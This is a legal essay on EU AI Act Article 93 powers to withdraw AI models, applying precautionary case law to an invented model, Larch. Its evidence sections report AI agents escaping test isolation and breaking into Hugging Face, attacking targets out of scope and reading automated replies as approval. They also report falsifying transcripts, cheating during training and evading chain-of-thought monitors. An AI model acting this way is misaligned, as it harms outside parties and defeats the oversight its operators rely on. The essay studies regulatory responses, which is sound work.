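The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three things that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
- mitigation measures, if the evaluation of a model under Article 92 has led to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk for the EU as a whole
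- restriction of the model's supply on the market, its withdrawal or its recall

The requirement of serious and substantiated concern appears only in the second item. On a literal reading, the Commission can ask a company to add a safeguard only after an evaluation has raised such a concern, but it can ask the company to withdraw the whole model whenever this is necessary and appropriate.

That seems backwards, and a company facing withdrawal would surely argue that the stricter condition must apply to the harsher measure as well. But the literal reading has a reasonable explanation. The third item must also cover providers who ignore their legal duties or refuse access to the model. If withdrawal always required a completed evaluation, a company could protect itself by obstructing it.

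The difference may matter less in practice than on paper. The word "necessary" requires proportionality, so the Commission would have to explain why mitigation was not enough, which it could hardly do without studying the model. The literal reading is better, but the Commission would take a large legal risk if it recalled a model on safety grounds without an evaluation. No court has yet interpreted the article.

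The condition for mitigation does not require proof of harm either. It requires a serious concern about a risk, supported by evidence, and the effects need only be foreseeable. This threshold is lower than the one in Fidenato, where it had to be evident that a product was likely to pose a serious risk, but higher than the "possibility of harmful effects" in the General Food Law.

It is hard to explain why the first item omits Article 55, which obliges the providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The Commission can fine a provider that neglects those duties, but it can apparently demand specific safeguards only under the second item, which has the stricter condition.

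Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding under Article 93 and close the matter.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The same maximum applies to giving misleading answers and to refusing access for an evaluation. Unlike the new rules for systems, Article 101 contains no daily penalties, and Article 93 does not let the Commission switch off a model itself. A very profitable company might prefer a fine to leaving the European market. The EU courts review the amount of a fine in full, but their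 review of a precautionary measure is usually more limited.

### Where precaution appears, and with what force

None of the articles on these powers mentions the precautionary principle. In the Omnibus, the phrase "precautionary measure" refers to the AI Office asking a national judge for permission to search premises in case permission turns out to be needed. The recitals state the aim of a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Recitals help judges interpret an unclear article but cannot create a power that the articles lack.

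Teichmann argues in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that precaution and proportionality shape the controls on a product before it reaches the market, since providers must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is a fair description of providers' duties, but it is less helpful to an authority that wants to stop a product already on sale.

The precautionary principle appears by name in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted to help providers meet their obligations. In a recital to the safety and security chapter, the signatories recognise the principle's importance, particularly for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess because data are missing or poor. They therefore accept that, when identifying risks, they should consider how the technology is likely to develop as well as what models do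 today.

The mention has limited legal force. Signing the code is voluntary, and the passage introduces the commitments but is not one of them. The European Parliament and Council noted in 2026 that such codes "have limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. A provider may still rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance. The passage concerns how companies identify risks and gives the Commission no additional power to withdraw a model.

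It could still be useful in an argument, because a company that has accepted precaution in its own risk assessments can't easily object that the Commission took an unproven danger seriously. Two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. For risks to health, the Commission can invoke precaution as a general principle of EU law, whether or not the Act mentions it.

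### Models that have not reached the market

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a system or model on the market, but it does apply to testing in real-world conditions. Under a recital, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps a laboratory's engineers write code might fall within that exception, though this is harder to argue if the code goes into a product for customers.

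Article 93 also has no measure for stopping a training run or a company's internal use of a model. The Commission can request that a company restrict a model's supply, withdraw it or recall it, but each of these presupposes that the company has supplied the model to somebody. The AI Office may still learn about an unreleased model early, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the computing threshold.

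This became a practical question in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argued the research exemption covers testing. A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. According to Punto Informatico, this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

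The official's position makes sense as policy, because an attack on people's servers matters to them whether or not the agent was on sale, but it is weaker as a reading of the Act. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use, and a company does not supply an agent that escapes. The exception for real-world testing also fits poorly, because the companies meant to keep these tests contained. The Commission's position would be much stronger if the model was already on the European market, because the duties to manage its risks and report serious incidents would then apply. Stan describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, which is hard to reconcile with either the exemption or the official's statement.

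### Foreign providers and copies already in circulation

A provider outside the EU is subject to the Act if it places a model or system on the EU market. Most foreign model providers must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission has little power over a company that keeps its model out of the EU, even if the model causes damage there. An order to withdraw a model from the EU market does not stop its use elsewhere. The Commission may also struggle to collect a fine from a company without assets in Europe.

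Recalling a model is easy when customers reach it over the internet, because the provider can cut off their access. Recall may be impossible if the provider has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, since anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 also do not have to comply until August 2027.

### Enforcement so far

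The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists "loss of control" among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address, along with cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

The AI Office sent its first information requests later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The Office asked developers of leading models about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that the requests were titled "Simple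 request for information", whereas Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding. Under the Omnibus, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" about a system, but Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from others for models, and a provider that ignored one would risk a fine.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases and where necessary. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier added the limit to extreme cases, which is not in Article 93. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also preparing secure test environments to examine advanced models itself. Without them, it would depend on the companies for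 much of the evidence it needs.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of that report, both companies had volunteered documents, and the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent its requests. The word "investigating" may overstate what had happened, since a month later, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, still described investigations as a possible next step.

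She had already sent both companies further questions on 6 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models had caused them. The last question bears directly on whether the research exemption applies. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

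Uuk also describes an open letter in which several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to use the whole range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Reports up to early December 2026 mention no order under the Act to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and no court case about such an order.

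## Applying the case law to an AI system whose danger cannot yet be shown

No authority is known to have used the AI Act to take a model off the market, so this case is invented. An American company called Corran sells a general-purpose model, Larch, to European customers over the internet. Hospitals use it to summarise patients' notes, banks to write software, and security teams to find flaws in their own networks. Many customers run it as an agent, meaning that it works through many-step tasks by itself, using a browser and other tools. In January 2027 the Commission requires Corran to withdraw Larch from the EU market because the model might act against its operators' instructions and cause large-scale harm. Corran sues to have the decision annulled.

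The company, the model and the order are fictional, but the evidence is real and mostly concerns OpenAI's models. In the example, Larch has the test record of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and Corran has OpenAI's history of incidents. The result depends on whether the Commission, when it acted, had only theoretical arguments and expert surveys, had test results too, or had reports of real incidents as well as both.

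### Does precaution cover this kind of harm?

The Commission would rely on the part of Article 93 that allows a withdrawal when "necessary and appropriate". As in the beef cases, the precautionary principle would help it argue that a measure can be necessary while the danger is unproven.

Corran would probably object that the precautionary principle does not apply here. The EU courts have applied it to health, consumer safety and the environment, and an agent that steals a company's source code harms none of these. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes public security, so the Commission can act against such harm. But Corran could say that the Commission must then show necessity in the ordinary way, without relying on the principle to resolve doubts in its favour.

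The Commission can avoid much of this argument by basing the order on attacks that would endanger health, such as shutting down a hospital's computers. It would then need evidence that Larch could carry out such an attack.

### Expert warnings alone

Developers train models by rewarding success, so in theory a model may learn to pursue success in ways nobody wanted, and a very capable one may work around the people who try to stop it. Many researchers take this seriously. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. It adds that these respondents put the odds of human extinction at 10% or higher, but it also cites a second survey for that figure, so a judge would want to know which researchers answered which question.

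Under Pfizer, scientific data must adequately support the risk. A survey provides data only on what researchers believe. Courts can still give weight to informed opinion, since SEAC's view of the link between BSE and CJD was also a judgment that nobody could confirm. But SEAC was explaining illness in ten patients, while the researchers surveyed in 2022 were predicting the effects of AI in general over many decades, before Larch existed. Nothing in their answers distinguishes Larch from any rival model. The closest ruling is the Norwegian corn flakes case, in which the EFTA Court rejected a prediction about future products as too conjectural.

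The risk assessment would be just as weak. A toxicologist can plot dose against injury and estimate how much of a substance people swallow, but there is no accepted method for estimating how likely a model is to disobey as it becomes more capable, or how much damage would follow. The lack of a number would not by itself make a halt unlawful, because the institutions had none for virginiamycin either. But they had studies supporting several steps in the feared chain of events, whereas the Commission would have only a description of the chain.

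Corran would add that the experts are divided. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the scientists in Pfizer were also divided and the Court did not have to choose between them. But those scientists disagreed about what the experiments meant, whereas the Commission, with only warnings about Larch, has no experiments to interpret.

The best argument for the order is that extinction would be irreversible. Even a small chance of an enormous loss can be a large risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If the chance is one in a billion, it is eight. There is no data to establish which of these probabilities is closer to the truth, or whether both are far too low. If the size of the loss could justify a ban at any probability above zero, the Commission would in effect be demanding zero risk, which Pfizer rules out. The seriousness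 of a harm lets an authority act on a lower probability, but the authority still needs evidence that there is some probability of harm.

Proportionality would also be a problem, because the Commission could have demanded documents and tested Larch first but would have done neither. It could reply, as in Bayer, that gathering information does not prevent harm, but in that case it already had EFSA's findings of risk.

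The Commission would find it hardest to explain when the order might end. If the theory is that a capable model may hide its intentions, good behaviour in a test is not evidence against the theory, and Corran could never show enough to bring Larch back. The General Court would very probably annul the order. The same warnings would, however, be a good reason for the AI Office to start testing Larch.

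### The scholarly dispute

Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree on the probability of a catastrophe, but argue that states must act anyway. In their view, precaution is a general principle of international law and, together with the human right to life, obliges governments to reduce the risk of extinction by regulating AI. They find existing laws inadequate, including the AI Act, which they believe does not directly address that risk.

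Their argument is about the duty of states to make rules. A government could accept all of it and still not know which model to withdraw, or on what evidence. The argument supports a new requirement that developers prove safety before selling, which would put the burden of proof on Corran, more than it supports an order against one model under the present Act.

Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, proposes a more limited use of precaution, which would stop authorities and companies from deploying certain systems when the data do not allow a complete evaluation. Her example is deepfake technology on platforms that children can use, because the psychological effects are unknown and the AI Act's labelling rules may not be enough. She concedes that this could slow innovation. Her example fits the case law better than Larch does, since children's mental health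 is clearly a health interest and the ban would cover one use on one kind of platform. An authority would still need some data on the harm, because uncertainty about the effects is not itself evidence of a risk.

Bronwyn Howell's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, distinguishes language models such as ChatGPT from the older "big data" systems for which regulators designed their risk frameworks. Howell considers those frameworks, which grew out of the precautionary principle, badly suited to the newer models and prefers rules for specific applications. She also repeats older criticisms of the principle, including that governments can use it to justify protectionism, a charge an American company facing the Commission would raise.

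Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, argued more broadly in a 2019 report that precaution undermines progress in AI. They favour an "innovation principle", under which governments should generally let new technologies proceed and add safeguards where these prove necessary, because most new technologies benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks.

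Howell's criticism applies most strongly to laws that classify systems in advance. It applies less to an order based on evidence about one model, which is close to the case-by-case regulation she wants. Castro and McLaughlin's default is sensible for most software, but it assumes that the harm will be modest and reversible, which the Commission and Corran dispute. Neither side can settle the dispute over Larch without evidence of how the model behaves.

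### Adding test results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, supplied some of that evidence in September 2026. It gave GPT-6 Astra security tasks in a simulation and recorded whether the model attacked targets outside the task's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5.

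AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval.

With results like these for Larch, the Commission would no longer be relying on conjecture. The closest ruling is Pfizer, and the closest evidence is the rat experiment, which also took place under artificial conditions. AISI's evidence is more direct in one respect, because it comes from testing the product itself rather than a stand-in. AISI cautiously concluded that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation.

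Corran would reply that the test was a simulation and nobody was attacked. AISI itself named simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation. It might then have attacked more freely because it believed nothing was real, or behaved better because it suspected that someone was watching. The judges would not try to settle whether this distorted the result, but they would check that the Commission had considered it.

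Corran's better point is that AISI had disabled the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. The test is therefore better evidence of the hazard than of the risk. The probability of harm in ordinary use depends on how often the model attempts an attack, how often the safeguards miss the attempt, and how often a missed attempt does damage. AISI measured only the first, in tasks that gave the model a reason to attack. If Corran's safeguards stopped 999 attempts in 1,000 (an invented figure), an attempt rate of 29.2% would leave about three unblocked attempts in every 10,000 such runs. If they stopped half, it would leave nearly 1,500.

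The Commission would therefore need evidence about the safeguards. AISI expects that isolating and monitoring models may also be necessary, but warns that both could become less reliable as models improve. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) supports this warning, reporting OpenAI's finding that Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Both sources give reasons to doubt the safeguards, but neither measures how often they fail.

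Corran would also present its own tests. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more inclined to do what its operators want. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's simulation of everyday use, monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks (about one in 1,600) and 73 for Sol. OpenAI thus found Astra safer than its predecessor, while AISI found it more dangerous.

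Both tests may be right, because a model can behave well in most jobs and badly in security work. The Commission could rely on AISI without making a manifest error, but it would have to explain why it preferred that evidence. If it ignored OpenAI's simulation, it would breach the duty to examine everything relevant. To support its choice, the Commission could cite an update to OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

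A model can also be rated low for disobedience and very high for capability. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber risks under its own framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Corran could hardly ask the judges to trust the reassuring ratings and disregard the Critical one.

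In AISI's December 2026 test, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol always failed. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The result is further evidence of capability and bears on how serious the harm would be if a model disobeyed. It does not show disobedience, because the testers had told the models to attack.

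The test has limits even on that question, because the safeguards were off, no human defenders were present, and a mistake in the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

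### Who assesses the tests, and how much risk is acceptable?

AISI is a British body, and the Commission cannot simply copy its conclusion. Under Alpharma, an authority may use reliable outside expertise if the authority can explain how the findings apply to the product. But the Court called that case exceptional, and the AI Office has the power to run its own evaluation. It would be much safer for the Office to repeat the test, once with Corran's safeguards off and once with them on. The milder measures in Article 93 require an evaluation anyway.

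A repeat test would not produce a complete risk assessment. AISI based its method partly on failures in earlier incidents, and it says that finding failures that no previous model has shown is still an open technical problem. This supports Howell's doubts about borrowing old risk frameworks. However, the law requires the Commission to obtain as thorough an assessment as the circumstances allow, and the Commission could not be expected to have solved a problem that remains open across the field.

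The Commission would then have to decide how much risk to accept. It might require that a model on general sale have no more than a remote chance of starting an unrequested attack on an essential service. It would not need to set a percentage, just as it did not need an agreed figure for bee losses in Bayer. But it would have to apply the same level to Corran's competitors, and 29.2% in one simulation means little until other companies' models have been tested in the same way.

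### A product with many uses

The test results come from an agent with network tools working on security tasks, so they don't show whether Larch is dangerous when a hospital clerk asks it to summarise a patient's notes. Denmark's vitamin ban failed because of a similar gap between the evidence and the products banned. The restrictions in Bayer distinguished between crops and methods of treatment, whereas a complete withdrawal of Larch would apply to every use alike.

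The Commission could answer that all these uses rely on one model, and that customers can turn a summarising tool into an agent by connecting it to other software. This is a real difficulty, but Corran supplies Larch over the internet, so it can limit the tools it offers, watch for suspicious activity, close accounts and reserve the most dangerous functions for customers it has checked. A few customers would get round these limits, and the judges in Bayer accepted a full ban on amateur use for a similar reason. But amateur gardeners had far less to lose than the hospitals and banks that use Larch.

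Corran could also point to steps it had already taken. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and testing, so that staff could review and interrupt dangerous activity. The Commission would have to explain why such measures were not enough for Larch.

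An order that rests on tests is therefore most open to challenge on proportionality. The General Court would probably annul the withdrawal of the whole model, because the Commission had evidence about only one kind of use and had not shown that the safeguards fail. Article 93 also allows restrictions, and there is a good chance the Court would uphold a restriction on Larch's use as an agent with open internet access.

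The order would also need a short review period. AISI's figure rose from zero to 29.2% over three OpenAI models, so test results can quickly become out of date. Larch might be obsolete before an eighteen-month period like the one in Gowan ended.

### Adding real incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they found ways around both limits and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

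Outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task and took part anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that others refused. The agents obtained limited private data and control of some of Hugging Face's servers.

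AISI had an incident of its own that month, when agents in 10 of 122 test runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Scientific American counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case Mythos 5 kept up possibly deceptive behaviour towards the maintainer of a software project, who rejected the code it offered. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. OpenAI notes that AISI had given the agents internet access without explicitly telling them which uses were allowed.

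The nearest precedent is now the BSE litigation. SEAC's announcement turned a theoretical link into a possibility, much as the July incidents did with the idea that agents might leave their assigned task and attack outsiders. But the patients in SEAC's announcement had the disease that people feared, whereas no agent has stopped a hospital from working. The Commission would therefore have to infer a risk of large-scale harm from smaller incidents. The case law permits this, since an authority need not wait for the harm itself, and AISI's December test makes the inference more plausible.

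### Was it the same model?

Corran's best defence would be that the incident involved a different product. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model that it never intended to release and ran with reduced safeguards. In later tests, running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and controls could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* likewise reports that customers cannot buy the tested configurations of the models in AISI's incident.

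The Commission can use a company's internal test as evidence about a model on sale, even though the Act's research exemption may prevent it from punishing the company for what happens in the test. The closest ruling is Alpharma, in which the court accepted evidence about related antibiotics. To rely on that ruling, the Commission would have to show that Corran trained Larch in much the same way as the research model, or that Larch behaves similarly.

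OpenAI's report would help with this. It found that the research model had been learning to cheat and to communicate without permission during training, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, had reproduced part of the attack and copied private data to a public page. Corran therefore could not easily claim that the problem was confined to the laboratory.

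Even a hundredfold reduction can leave too much risk, depending on the starting rate and on how many people use the model. If agents attacked in 10% of hard security tasks without protection (another invented figure), the reduction would leave one attack per 1,000 such tasks. That rate might be acceptable for a few carefully watched experiments but not for millions of tasks.

Corran would argue that ordinary customers do not set such tasks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents misbehaved mostly when they were stuck. Corran's point is fair, but customers also set impossible tasks, usually without knowing it.

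### Evidence in the developer's hands

Almost everything known about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI or from people it invited. OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigators could examine, which left out the first signs of trouble in May, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR says that it stands by its conclusions and that the report notes any important information that is missing. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions.

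The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI tools they describe as often unreliable.

A court that requires independent and transparent expert advice might hesitate to rely on such a report if it were the Commission's only source. But Corran, as the developer, would be badly placed to complain, because it set the limits and the report's main findings are unfavourable to it. Courts usually have more reason to distrust a company's evidence when that evidence supports the company.

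The Commission should still try to get the records itself. In May 2026 it had no hands-on access to the most advanced models and was relying on companies to offer it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Since August it has been able to demand information. Each demand must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, as Mondaq explains, so a refusal would be documented. Corran could not convincingly argue that the Commission should have studied records that Corran had withheld, but the Commission would be at fault for the gap if it had never asked for them.

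### Can the developer's controls replace a ban?

The Court upheld the beef ban partly because Britain had controls but they were failing in slaughterhouses. The Commission could make the same argument about Corran. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the staff who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what the agents were doing.

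The timing matters for the argument about irreversible harm. Agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July and were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. SCAN was willing to leave virginiamycin on sale because monitoring would reveal a problem in time. That reasoning fails if agents can begin an attack within three days of regaining a way to communicate and the developer takes eleven days to notice.

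Corran would answer that it has since fixed the problem. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If these improvements were in place when the Commission adopted the order, the Commission would have to address them and could not rely only on what went wrong in July. Its case would be much stronger if the AI Office had tested the new controls and found that they failed.

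A hosted model also differs from an antibiotic or a cow because its developer can switch it off within hours. This weakens the case for withdrawing it early, as long as somebody notices the danger in time. The case for acting early is stronger for a model whose weights are public, although an order would achieve less once copies are circulating.

### Rivals, replacements and lost benefits

Corran would ask why the Commission had singled it out. Britain's discrimination argument failed because almost all BSE cases were British. In AISI's incident, by contrast, most of the unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's model, and OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have similar abilities. The Commission would have to produce evidence that Larch was more dangerous than the models it left on sale, or act against those as well.

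The same facts raise a question about suitability. If Larch were withdrawn, its customers would move to other models, some with weaker safeguards or none. Security teams would lose a tool for finding flaws before attackers do, at a time when Haigh is urging organisations to fix them within hours. Sunstein's objection is especially hard to answer here, because withdrawing the model could increase the kind of harm that the order is meant to prevent.

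The comparison of costs that BASF Agro calls for would therefore have to cover the replacements. A short internal paper might be enough if officials had asked hospitals, banks and security firms what they would use instead and considered whether it was safer. Corran should supply its own evidence on the replacements, which the manufacturers in Bayer failed to do.

Health takes precedence over Corran's profits, but hospitals may have health reasons for keeping Larch. The Commission could give them time to switch, or exempt uses in which the model has no access to outside systems.

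### Reasons and a review date

Even after real incidents, a total and immediate withdrawal would be open to legal challenge. The Commission could show that the risk was supported by evidence, that the consequences could be serious and that the developer's controls had failed. But it might still be unable to show that the incidents are good evidence about Larch as customers use it, or to justify including harmless uses in the withdrawal. The judges might uphold a short withdrawal if Corran had refused to let the AI Office test its new safeguards, or if the incidents had involved Larch itself in normal use. Otherwise, a restriction on agents would be much easier to defend.

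In its reasons, the Commission should separate what testers observed in Larch from what it infers from related models. It should explain why it preferred AISI's results to Corran's, what it thinks of the safeguards, and why it rejected each milder measure Corran proposed. If the Act's scientific panel had advised against withdrawal, the Commission would have to answer that advice with reasoning of a comparable scientific level.

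The review date should depend on work that someone will actually do. METR has called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave and whether a developer's remedies address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Commission could therefore set a review after six months and list conditions for Larch's return, such as an AI Office test with the safeguards on and access to the training records.

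The Commission would also have to decide whether the order covers later versions. If the order names only Larch, Corran could release a successor the following week, and the Commission would need to show that its evidence about the old model applies to the new one. If the order covers every future Corran model, it would ban products that do not exist yet, based only on evidence about existing ones.
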